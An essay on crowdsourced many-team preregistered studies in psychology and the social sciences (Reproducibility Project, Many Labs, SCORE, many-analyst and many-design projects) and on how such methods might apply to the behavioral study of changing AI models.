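# Crowdsourced many-team preregistered studies as a model for credible AI behavioral science

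## What a many-team preregistered study is and why it has been proposed for AI

In a many-team study, several independent research teams work on one question under a common plan. The organizers preregister the study by filing a public, time-stamped plan of hypotheses, methods and analysis before anyone collects data. Psychologists developed this approach during the 2010s, after many findings published in their journals failed to replicate. AI researchers now have similar doubts about their own results, and several have called for adopting parts of this approach.

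Replication means testing a published claim again with new data. Reproduction means recomputing a published result from the original data, with or without the original code. Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) point out in *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* that usage varies between fields. But the difference matters a lot when studying software that its maker can withdraw.

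### Why psychology changed its methods

Small samples were a large part of the trouble. Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and a researcher compares 20 treated people with 20 untreated ones. The standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the truth, is about 0.32. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the treatment did nothing, is below 0.05. In this study, the observed difference must be about 0.64 standard deviations to reach that threshold. The study will therefore miss the effect most of the time, and when it does detect the effect, the estimate will be at least twice the true size.

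Such errors would average out if journals published everything. But according to Korbmacher and colleagues, editors and reviewers preferred novel results that supported the hypothesis, many journals resisted null findings and replications, and negative results ended up in the "file drawer". As a result, a disproportionate share of published findings were overestimates produced by chance.

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices in an analysis, such as which outliers to drop or which subgroup to test, that let a researcher knowingly or unknowingly steer a study towards a wanted result. If there is no effect and a researcher tries five independent analyses, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty analyses it is 64%. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the chance rises more slowly. Researchers call the deliberate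 version p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recalls the case of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, whose claims about plate sizes and overeating shaped public policy until investigators found that the laboratory had repeatedly re-sliced its data. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers.

Preregistration limits this freedom because the researcher commits to one analysis before seeing any data. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews and accepts the plan before the results are known, so the editors cannot select for exciting outcomes either.

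### The Reproducibility Project: Psychology

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which had 270 contributing authors, reported replications of 100 experimental and correlational studies. The studies came from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Coordinators released the articles in small batches, starting with the first 20 from each journal, so that teams could not search the whole literature for easy targets. By default, each team repeated the last experiment in its article. Each team asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on its plan, registered the plan publicly, and ran the study. A second analyst then independently recomputed every result.

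Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a significant effect. On average, the replications of those 97 had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported (a statistical power of 0.92), so about 89 should have succeeded if the original effects were real and accurately measured. Only 35 (36%) did. The average effect size, expressed as a correlation coefficient, fell by about half, from 0.403 to 0.197.

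The share of studies that replicated depends on how replication is measured. It was 39% by the teams' own judgment, 47% by whether the original estimate lay within the replication's margin of error, and 68% when the old and new data were pooled, assuming the old data were unbiased. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a later tally that added 207 other replications and put the share at 64%. A replication can also fail because some unnoticed detail of the sample or setting differs, so it would be wrong to conclude that two thirds of psychology is false.

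Among original findings with a p-value below 0.001, 20 of 32 replicated, compared with 2 of 11 among those above 0.04. The expertise of the original and replicating teams made little difference to whether a finding replicated. This pattern is what one would expect if weak studies and selective publication had inflated the published results, and it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the replicators simply did poor work.

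The project retested nearly every finding only once, a limit that later work tried to remedy. The Open Science Collaboration called this evidence "broad-and-shallow", meaning informative about the field but imprecise about any one effect. Many teams have to study the same effect to learn whether it is real, how large it is and where it holds.

### How such a study runs

In *How to build up big team science*, Baumgartner, Alessandroni and colleagues (2023) give a practical account based on projects they helped run. One is ManyBabies, a network of infant research labs whose first study tested whether babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them.

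A project usually starts with a core group of two to five people who put out an open call for laboratories through mailing lists, social media and unsolicited emails. Each laboratory needs an incentive to join. ManyBabies, for example, offered authorship to any that tested at least 16 infants by an established procedure.

The leaders then draft a common protocol, and the collaborators criticize it. The Many Smiles Collaboration, a project on facial expression and emotion, spent nearly a year on its design with a small group of experts, then changed it substantially in response to the wider group's comments.

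The next step is preregistration, often as a Registered Report. Baumgartner and colleagues recommend that format partly because a laboratory risks less when a journal has already accepted the paper in principle, regardless of the results. The teams recruit participants and collect data only after this step, and they must deliver the data in a shared format. The guide warns of mismatched data files, among other mishaps.

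The central analysis pools the results. In the simplest version, team *i* contributes an estimate *yᵢ* with standard error *sᵢ*, and the pooled effect is

Σ(*yᵢ* / *sᵢ*²) / Σ(1 / *sᵢ*²),

so that precise estimates count for more. The analysts also check whether the teams' estimates lie further apart than their standard errors would explain. The excess is heterogeneity: real variation in an effect across labs, designs, analyses or AI models, beyond chance. A single laboratory with a single design has no means of measuring it, and for many practical purposes it matters as much as the average.

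Finally, the contributors publish together, sharing credit among anywhere from a handful to hundreds of people. The Psychologist reported that Brian Nosek, a leader of the Reproducibility Project, acknowledged at the project's press conference that the volunteers would get little individual recognition for their time.

### Three forms

Many-team studies differ in what the teams share and what each decides for itself.

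In a multi-lab study, each team runs the same protocol on its own participants to test whether an effect holds across places and populations. The first ManyBabies study relaxed this design slightly by having laboratories around the world use one of three set procedures. The organizers compared results by procedure and by the infants' native language.

In a many-analyst study, each team analyzes the same data in its own way, so any disagreement between the teams' conclusions has to come from the analysis. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a project led by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, in which many teams received the same brain-imaging dataset.

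In a many-design study, each team designs its own experiment to test the same hypothesis. Justin Landy and colleagues invited 15 research groups to do this. *Two Challenges to “Embodied Cognition” Research And How to Overcome Them* praises the approach because the groups worked independently and preregistered each study, and a pooled analysis could then show how much the answer depended on each team's design choices.

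Some projects combine these forms. In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, teams submitted 252 ideas for raising Americans' commitment to democratic principles, and the organizers tested 25 of them in one survey experiment with about 32,000 people.

### The two objects of AI behavioral science

*AI Behavioral Science* (Jackson, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides the new field into three themes: assessing how AI systems behave, using AI as a tool for research on people, and understanding how people and AI interact. *The Psychological Science of Artificial Intelligence* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes four areas, including the psychology of designing AI. Excluding AI design and AI as a research tool leaves two objects of study: the behavior of models and the effects of AI on people.

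Most current work concerns language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. Sampling settings, such as "temperature", control how randomly the model chooses each next word, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A model version is one release of a model, and a snapshot is a dated release that the provider promises not to alter. "GPT-4" is therefore too vague for a scientific report, and Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks for exact identifiers such as "gpt-4-0125-preview". Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers fixed in training, and can keep and run the model unchanged. Closed models stay on the provider's computers, and researchers use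 them over the internet.

A specification is the complete set of choices that define an experiment on a model, including the exclusions and the statistical test. Vaccaro notes that trying another specification takes seconds and costs cents, whereas researchers who study people must recruit and pay them. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 specifications of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to drift towards a number seen beforehand. Depending on the specification, the models showed strong human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse.

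In psychology, additional laboratories supplied participants, who were scarce, but a single laboratory can ask a model the same question ten thousand times. Ten laboratories that send the same prompt with the same settings to the same model snapshot can catch one another's coding errors, but otherwise they learn little more than one laboratory could with more runs. If each laboratory writes its own prompts and scoring rules, the group samples specifications that a single team would have left out. The many-design form therefore looks the most promising for studying model behavior, and a plain multi-lab study the least.

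Researchers usually study AI's effects on people with a randomized comparison between people who have access to an AI system and people who don't. A study of how access changes people's performance on a task is called an uplift study. Participants differ in skill, language and occupation, they are expensive, and they learn during the experiment, so researchers can't reset them for another try. Human participants also add administrative work. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) needed approval from an ethics committee and informed consent from every participant, while *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a set of experiments on groups of interacting language models, involved no human participants. The multi-lab form keeps its original purpose for questions about people, but the treatment is now a model version, and laboratories that start at different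 times may give their participants different versions.

### What the method could cure

These methods have been proposed for AI because AI research shows signs of psychology's old faults. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested five prompting techniques that earlier work had said would influence models' reasoning, and found almost no statistically significant differences across six models of that period. In the summer of 2026 the group Second Look Research tried to replicate AI safety papers and, according to *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, found incomplete code and settings that did not match the published text. Collins, in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, criticizes studies of how people interact with AI and contrasts them with psychology, where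 preregistration and open materials are becoming common.

Most proposals for reform address one component at a time. Vaccaro wants preregistration for experiments on AI agents, models that act with some independence in a task. *Reproducibility* (2025) adds higher statistical power and the publication of negative results, on the ground that policymakers cannot govern well on unreliable findings. *Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay from the research organization Transluce, calls existing studies "fairly ad hoc" and asks for shared infrastructure that many independent groups could contribute to. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* already brings several teams together to test how well AI agents carry out research.

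In *Principles for meta science and AI safety replications*, the founder of Second Look Research prefers a dedicated, paid team to a crowd, because outsiders have little incentive to replicate other people's work and even a minimal replication can use thousands of dollars of computing. These are objections to relying on volunteers, and they leave open whether several funded teams would do better than one.

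The harder difficulty is that the models being studied change. The Reproducibility Project ran from 2011 to 2014 on articles from 2008, and nobody expected human memory to have changed in the meantime. Thomas and colleagues filed a preregistration on March 25, 2026, and their paper, which appeared in June, already reported on six newly released models that met the preregistered criteria. *Alignment Backfire* had to update the registration of one of its studies twice because of model substitutions. Providers also alter and withdraw older models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, explicitly makes its stored measurements the reference for its numbers and its protocol the reference for anyone studying new models. Results can be reproduced from stored measurements indefinitely, but replicating them on the same closed models may not remain possible.

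Suppose a later team repeats a published experiment on a newer model and doesn't find the effect. The first result may have been an artifact of one specification, or the new model may really behave differently. Rerunning the experiment on the original model would distinguish between these explanations. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can do this, but if the model is closed, it becomes impossible once the provider withdraws that version.

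More teams and a plan fixed in advance can reduce selective reporting, expose results that depend on one prompt, and supply enough participants for studies of people. They do not by themselves provide temporal validity, the extent to which a finding made at one time still holds later, because the models keep changing. Coordinating the teams also takes months, and by then the finding may no longer be of interest.

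## What multi-lab replications in psychology found

The Reproducibility Project retested nearly every finding only once, so critics could blame a failure on the laboratory that ran the retest. In a multi-lab study, dozens of laboratories retest the same finding, and the variation in their results indicates how much the effect depends on the place and the participants.

### Many Labs 1 and 2

The first large project of this kind began in February 2013 with a call for collaborators on an online forum. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported the results of the project, which psychologists now call Many Labs 1. The organizers combined 12 short experiments, which had originally produced 13 effects, into one browser-based session. The 36 samples included 6,344 people in total. Of the samples, 25 were American and 11 came from other countries; 27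 completed the session in a laboratory and nine online. Each team had to test at least 80 people, follow the protocol as written and post a video simulating its procedure.

Ten of the 13 effects replicated, and a few, including anchoring, were stronger than in the original studies. An eleventh, that imagining a meeting with a member of another ethnic or religious group reduces prejudice, was barely distinguishable from zero, and only four of the 36 samples showed a significant reduction. The two clear failures were both cases of priming, the idea that brief exposure to a concept shifts later judgments. Seeing the American flag did not make people more conservative, and seeing money did not make them more supportive of the existing social system. Each of these effects was significant in just one sample, fewer than the about two in 36 expected by chance, and the flag result was in the opposite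 direction to the one predicted.

The organizers deliberately included effects they knew to be robust, so the replication rate of 10 out of 13 does not estimate how much of psychology is sound.

In 2018, Richard Klein and a larger group published *Many Labs 2*, which tested 28 findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples received each protocol, and outside experts reviewed the protocols before data collection. Fifteen of the findings (54%) replicated, meaning that the effect was significant and in the original direction. Tightening the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0001 removed only one of them, which indicates that each test had a lot of data.

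The median effect also fell, from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications, and nine of the 28 effects were in the opposite direction to the original. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.60, a researcher needs about 45 people in each of two groups. An effect of 0.15 requires about 700 per group, which few psychology laboratories can recruit alone.

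### A Registered Replication Report on one famous effect

In a Registered Replication Report, many laboratories follow one protocol to retest a single published effect, using the Registered Report format. One of the best known tested "professor priming". In the original experiment, people who had thought about professors then answered more trivia questions correctly than people who had thought about soccer hooligans. Researchers had cited that work more than 800 times, but many doubted it by the time the replication began.

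The replication included 4,493 students at 23 laboratories in 13 countries. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, report a pooled difference between the two groups of 0.14 percentage points in correct answers, which is negligible in practice. In another report in the series, also with 23 laboratories, the pooled effect was 0.00 for ego depletion, the theory that a demanding mental task temporarily weakens self-control on the next one.

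### Replication across the social sciences

Organizers of multi-lab studies tend to choose famous or disputed effects that take a few minutes to test. In April 2026, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues reported replications of a broader sample in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. The sample covered 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. The replications were part of SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. SCORE involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

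About half of the claims replicated (55.1% if every claim counts equally, 49.3% if every paper does). For roughly one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which means the share of variation explained fell from about 6% to about 1%. Small replication samples can't explain most of the failures, since the median replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Success rates did not differ reliably between disciplines, and psychology's rate of 49% was close to the average.

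As in the Reproducibility Project, the replication rate depends on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original data with the new data. The lowest comes from requiring the original estimate to lie within the replication's margin of error, which counts a real effect as a failure if the original study overestimated it.

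SCORE's organizers drew papers at random, but a replication went ahead only if a team had the interest and means to run it. Many teams took part, but most claims were retested only once, so SCORE was mostly not a multi-lab study. Its results are therefore informative about the published literature but much less so about variation between sites.

A smaller project had already found a similar replication rate, 14 out of 26, for experiments conducted entirely online. Between January 2022 and October 2023, five teams in the United States, Europe and Singapore reran the 26 experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowdwork platform the original researchers had used. The teams preregistered every replication and invited comments from the original authors. They chose samples large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds of the original size. The average sample was 1,018 people,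 compared with 292 in the original studies.

The organizers had chosen most of these studies through a market in which researchers bet on the outcomes. Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, but only four of the 12 with the lowest did. So informed people can partly recognize a weak finding in advance. Computer models now have some of this ability, though it is uneven. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner, August 2026) reported on a competition to predict 41 replications in health behavior. Of the claims that the models rated in the top fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But only eight of the 15 teams beat a forecast that used no information. Predictions of this quality are too rough to replace a replication, but they could help organizers decide which claims deserve testing in dozens of laboratories.

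### How much laboratories differ

To separate heterogeneity from sampling noise, analysts usually write the estimate from laboratory *i* as

*yᵢ* = μ + *uᵢ* + *eᵢ*,

where μ is the average effect, *eᵢ* is sampling error with standard error *sᵢ*, and *uᵢ* is the amount by which the true effect in that laboratory departs from the average. Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of the *uᵢ*. If the average effect is 0.40 and tau is 0.10, about 95% of laboratories have a true effect between 0.20 and 0.60. If tau is zero, they all have the same one.

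The standard test for heterogeneity uses the statistic

*Q* = Σ (*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)² / *sᵢ*²,

where *ȳ* is the pooled effect. When *k* laboratories differ only by chance, *Q* comes to *k* − 1 on average, and a much larger value is evidence of real differences. Many analysts also report

*I*² = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

in which σ² is the typical squared standard error. *I*² is the share of the visible variation that is real, and researchers often treat 25%, 50% and 75% as small, medium and large.

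These labels can mislead because *I*² depends on sample size. Suppose tau is 0.10 and each laboratory tests 100 people in two equal groups, so the standard error is about 0.20. *I*² is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 20%. If each laboratory tests 400 people, the standard error halves and *I*² rises to 50%, although the laboratories differ as much as before. Tau doesn't depend on sample size, but it is in the units of the outcome, so a tau for correlations is not comparable with a tau for differences between group averages.

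In *Many Labs 2* the *Q* test detected heterogeneity in 11 of the 28 effects, most of which were among the largest. Only one effect had a tau above 0.20, and eight more were near or slightly above 0.10. The analysts converted nearly all of the effects to correlations, where a tau of 0.10 corresponds to about 0.20 standard deviations or more, so the differences between sites for those eight were modest but not negligible. But whether an effect appeared at all rarely depended on the site. According to the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated*, the findings that failed to replicate failed in almost all of the samples, and those with large effects replicated in almost all. It made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or whether they lived in a rich Western country.

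In Many Labs 1, Klein and colleagues had similarly found that the choice of effect accounted for about 75% of the variation in their results, while the choice of sample accounted for about 0.5%.

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues then analyzed 68 effects from 13 multi-lab projects, including both of these. Heterogeneity was not statistically significant for 48 of the effects, and was most likely zero to small for 49. Larger effects tended to vary more. Some of the exceptions have obvious explanations. For example, one anchoring task asked for the population of Chicago, which people who live nearby are more likely to know. However, even these projects had on average only a 43% chance of detecting small heterogeneity, so they are much stronger evidence against large differences between sites than against small ones.

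### What many laboratories add

If sites differ this little, a project with 36 laboratories yields less new information about generality than its scale suggests. Suppose each laboratory tests 100 people and tau is 0.10. The standard error of the pooled effect is √((0.01 + 0.04) / 36), or about 0.037. A single laboratory that tested all 3,600 people would estimate its own local effect with a standard error of 0.033, but its standard error for the average effect across sites would be about 0.105, because the local effect may be atypical. Using 36 sites therefore cuts the standard error for that average by about two thirds. If tau is zero, the two designs are equally precise, and the only statistical benefit of having many laboratories is that together they can recruit 3,600 participants.

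Using many independent teams also makes the result more trustworthy. The teams are unlikely to all make the same local mistake, no single team can withhold an unwelcome result, and the original author can't attribute a failed replication to one careless assistant. Many sites are also needed because nobody knows beforehand how much the effect varies between them (tau). Some psychologists argued that their effects depended on culture and setting, a reasonable hypothesis that could only be tested across many sites.

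The low figures for tau apply only to close repetitions, though. *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective* (Linden and Hönekopp, 2020) compared 57 multi-lab replications with 150 ordinary meta-analyses, which pool studies that address the same question with different designs and materials. Average tau was 0.09 standard deviations in the replications and 0.33 in the meta-analyses. With an average effect of 0.45, a tau of 0.33 means that true effects range from about −0.20 to 1.10, so two studies may both be correct even if one finds a very large effect and the other a small effect in the opposite direction. Part of the gap arises because effects were larger in the meta-analyses, but their tau was still 0.27 after adjusting for this. The features the meta-analysts had proposed as explanations accounted for hardly any of the variation.

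So the choice of procedure appears to matter much more than the choice of laboratory, and a multi-lab study holds the procedure fixed. Stanley and Doucouliagos (2019) likewise describe the small heterogeneity in Many Labs 2 as what remains after careful and exact replication. This small heterogeneity does not show that psychological effects are stable in general.

### Fidelity and expertise

Researchers whose findings failed to replicate have often replied that the replicators lacked some skill or unknowingly changed a detail that mattered. Many Labs 1 addressed this objection for flag priming by using the original images and adding questions to test conditions that the original researchers thought might be important, such as how strongly a participant identified as American. It concluded that none of these conditions restored the effect among about 4,670 American participants, although two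 of the five tests came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

If an effect were real but delicate, some laboratories should find it and others not, because they differ in skill and setting, and tau, the spread between laboratories, should be above zero. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found little such spread among the 22 effects in their collection that they could express in standard deviations and whose average was indistinguishable from zero. The mean tau was 0.018, and the estimate was exactly zero for 14 of the 22.

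This argument fails if the common protocol is flawed, because every laboratory would then miss the effect equally. Charles Ebersole and colleagues designed Many Labs 5 to test that possibility. They took ten studies from the Reproducibility Project whose original authors had objected to the replication plan before data collection. The team revised the plans, sent them through formal peer review, and ran the unrevised and revised versions side by side in several laboratories. The two versions produced effects of about the same size, and both were far smaller than the effects in the original studies.

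Many Labs 4 directly tested the value of expertise in replicating a classic finding that people defend their own culture more strongly after a reminder of death. Some laboratories used a protocol prepared with advice from the original authors, and others worked out their own from the published article. Neither group obtained the effect, so the comparison couldn't show whether expert advice helps. Ten disputed studies and one classic are not many, but they make it hard to blame failed replications on poor fidelity by default. Anyone who offers that explanation should name the detail they think mattered and test it.

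A related complaint is that most participants in these projects were students or people recruited online, and that the tasks were short. Many Labs 2 included samples from well beyond the West, but a student in Istanbul may resemble a student in Ohio more than either resembles an elderly patient. The results don't show that effects on children, patients or employees would be equally uniform.

### Repeating a flawed measure

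I can be right that an instrument always gives the same reading and still be wrong about what it measures.

Many Labs 1 confirmed that women show more negative implicit attitudes to mathematics than men on a test that times how quickly people sort words. Replication in 36 laboratories can establish that the difference in scores is real, but not that the scores reflect attitudes. Tyner and colleagues note that in SCORE, too, an original study and its replication may share a confound or a faulty measure, in which case the result will be replicable but misinterpreted.

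Scale can make this worse, because a very precise estimate looks authoritative. The best reply is that a multi-lab study has the narrower purpose of establishing whether a procedure produces a result, since debating the meaning of a result that doesn't occur has little point. Researchers theorized about professor priming for years before anyone ran that check on a large scale. Once a result is secure, finding out what it means requires different measures and designs, rather than more laboratories using the first design.

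### What depends on people staying the same

A failed replication counts against the original study only if the thing under study has not changed in between. For people, this is usually a fair assumption. Many Labs 1 repeated a 1941 experiment that had found Americans more willing to say that speeches against democracy should not be "allowed" than that they should be "forbidden". Some seventy years later, the wording had a stronger effect than in the original.

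Circumstances had changed, however, so the organizers had to adapt the materials. The 1936 study attributed a quotation to either Thomas Jefferson or Lenin, and the replication attributed it to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. A question about communist reporters became one about North Korea. Tyner and colleagues ask whether a replication of a 2009 study that used President Obama as its stimulus should use Obama again or the current president. The answer depends on which feature the original claim was about, so every replication requires a judgment about what must stay the same. The Many Labs 4 team accepted that the conditions for the effect it was testing might no longer exist.

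Several of psychology's lessons apply even if the AI models being studied change quickly. Published effects are likely to be too large, so a replication should have enough data to detect an effect half the published size or smaller. Teams should commit to publishing before they know the result. Tau is also a useful measure for any set of studies, including one in which the same experiment is run on 20 different AI models.

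Other lessons transfer less easily to AI models. A failure to replicate on a successor model is only weak evidence against the original study. The expectation that sites will differ little comes from studies of 68 effects in people, so it is no guide to how much model versions differ.

Pooling results also becomes harder if the provider replaces the model during the study. Suppose 20 laboratories study how an AI assistant affects people's work, and ten use the old version and ten the new. Any difference between the two groups could come from the model or from the laboratories, and a single tau for all 20 would combine both sources of variation. The organizers can avoid this by having every laboratory randomly assign its participants between the two versions, if both are available at the same time.

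## What happens when many teams analyse or design the same study

In a multi-lab study, every laboratory follows the same procedure, so the study cannot measure how much a result depends on choices that another competent team would have made differently. In many-analyst studies, teams choose their own analysis, and in many-design studies they design their own experiments. Results have usually varied much more between these teams than between laboratories following one protocol.

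### One dataset, many analyses

An early example is *Many analysts, one data set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), which asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Every team received the same records of players in the top divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain. The version of the data described in the documentation for the mverse software (*Number of cards given for each referee-player pair in soccer*) covers 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, with two independent ratings of each player's skin tone.

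The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The median means that darker-skinned players had 31% higher odds of a red card, while the lowest estimate means that they had 11% lower odds. Twenty teams found a significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their peers' ratings of the analyses each explained little of the spread.

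The brain-imaging project led by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer had more teams and a more complicated dataset. According to *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 teams received scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. All but one of the teams had published brain-imaging research before. They had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region, using their usual methods of analysis. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average across the hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, and the most possible was 50%.

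No two teams used the same sequence of steps. The best single predictor of a positive finding was the smoothness of a team's statistical map of the brain, but it accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. On two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that showed the opposite pattern to most other teams' maps, and at least four of the seven had specified their models wrongly.

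The teams' maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. When the organizers pooled the maps, they found support for four of the hypotheses, but a majority of teams had endorsed only one of those four. A yes-or-no answer leaves out much of what a team has learned, so a project that only counts these answers can miss an effect that is clear in the combined data.

Teams analyzing the same data don't always disagree this much. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups analyzed shared data from fNIRS, a method that records brain activity with light. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses.

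### How much of the spread can anyone explain?

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to trace disagreement between teams to its causes. The organizers gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and immigration figures, and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Each team submitted its analysis plan before running its models. The organizers promised authorship to every team that finished, whatever it found, which removed the usual reason to hunt for a significant result.

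The teams produced 1,253 usable estimates. Just over half were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. The organizers coded 107 features that recurred across the models and teams. Features of the research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, characteristics of the researchers explained at most 1.2%, and about 95% was unexplained.

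Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The data contained six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration, and immigration might well affect attitudes to pensions and to unemployment benefits differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that the study had imitated a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. I think both are right, because a loosely worded claim can be tested in different ways and published papers often make such claims.

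About three years after the original study, one of its organizers proposed ideology as a cause of some of the spread. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that teams favoring immigration found more positive effects than teams opposing it, and that five design decisions accounted for about two thirds of the gap. The difference was small in the raw data and became significant only after adjustment, mainly for the researchers' disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, replied that the association depended on a coding error that had effectively dropped 80 contrary data points from four teams. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* describes 84 models, 81 of which showed no significant effect of ideology. But Borjas and Breznau had run 883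 models and, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, found a significant effect in nearly 88% of them. The coding objection makes the ideology finding too fragile to rely on. The dispute also shows that running hundreds of specifications doesn't settle a question if one group chooses them all.

### Stricter instructions and a broader sample

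To test whether vague questions cause the disagreement, *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) had 146 teams estimate the same effect three times, with less freedom each time. The teams estimated how much DACA, a US program for immigrants who arrived as children, changed the chance that the people it affected worked full-time. With few constraints, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the organizers prescribed which people to compare, the span rose to 4.0 points, largely because some teams did not fully follow the instructions. When the organizers also supplied cleaned data, the span fell to 2.4 points.

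The final drop in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence. The evidence about sample sizes is much stronger. In the first round, the interquartile range of the teams' sample sizes was 295,187 observations. Prescribing the comparison cut this to 29,144, and supplying cleaned data removed nearly all of the rest. Most of the disagreement about whom to analyze therefore came from the teams' choice of research design, and a smaller part came from data cleaning. Peer review between rounds had no detectable effect on the estimates.

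All these projects might exaggerate the problem, because their organizers may have picked questions on which analysts were likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) addressed this by using a stratified random sample of 100 studies from the SCORE program. At least five analysts independently re-examined one claim from each study, producing 504 reanalyses. Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

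Effect sizes were less robust. Only 34% of the new estimates lay within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and the mean effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The data were the same, so sampling luck cannot explain the drop. Either the original researchers tended to choose analyses that gave larger effects, or the reanalysts tended to choose ones that gave smaller effects. All of a study's analysts confirmed its original conclusion in nearly half of the experiments but in fewer than a third of the observational studies, which fits the common view that experiments leave analysts fewer choices. The sample excluded studies whose data were unavailable or whose results the organizers could not reproduce, so the published literature may be less robust than this sample.

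### One question, many experiments

Many-design studies let research teams decide what participants see and do, which analysts given a finished dataset cannot. In a 2020 project by Justin Landy and colleagues, research groups designed their own experiments to test five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition. Each hypothesis had 12 or 13 designs, and the organizers ran the whole set twice. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) reported an average tau of about 0.4 standard deviations for the four hypotheses with comparable measures, more than four times the average for multi-lab replications. If the average effect were 0.2, a tau of 0.4 would mean that 95% of designs had true effects between about −0.6 and 1.0.

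Huber and colleagues then ran a larger project on one question, whether competition affects moral behavior. They randomly chose 50 of 95 submitted designs, and 45 teams delivered working experiments. The organizers recruited 18,123 people through one online platform and randomly assigned them to the designs, about 400 to each. Differences between the results therefore could not come from differences between the groups of participants.

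The teams interpreted the question in very different ways. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and could lie to win a bonus. In another, they competed at positioning sliders on a screen and then decided how much money to give to charity. In a third, the team awarded symbolic medals and measured whether participants would pay to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

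On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations when the organizers applied one standard analysis to every design. Seven designs showed an effect in that direction at the 5% level, two showed the opposite, and the other 36 showed no significant effect. The standard deviation of the true effects across designs (tau) was estimated at 0.169, about twice the average effect. Peer ratings of the designs' quality explained almost none of this variation, and three coded features of the designs, such as whether the competition was for money, together explained only 6.4%. Uneven dropout in four designs may have inflated both the average and the spread somewhat.

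Researchers who want to generalize beyond one design get a more precise estimate by spreading participants across many. A single design with 400 people had a standard error of about 0.108. Generalizing from it to the other defensible designs requires adding the variation between designs (tau, 0.169), which raises the standard error to √(0.108² + 0.169²), or 0.20. Giving all 18,123 people to that one design would lower it only to 0.17, because more participants don't reduce tau. Dividing them among 45 designs lowers it to 0.03.

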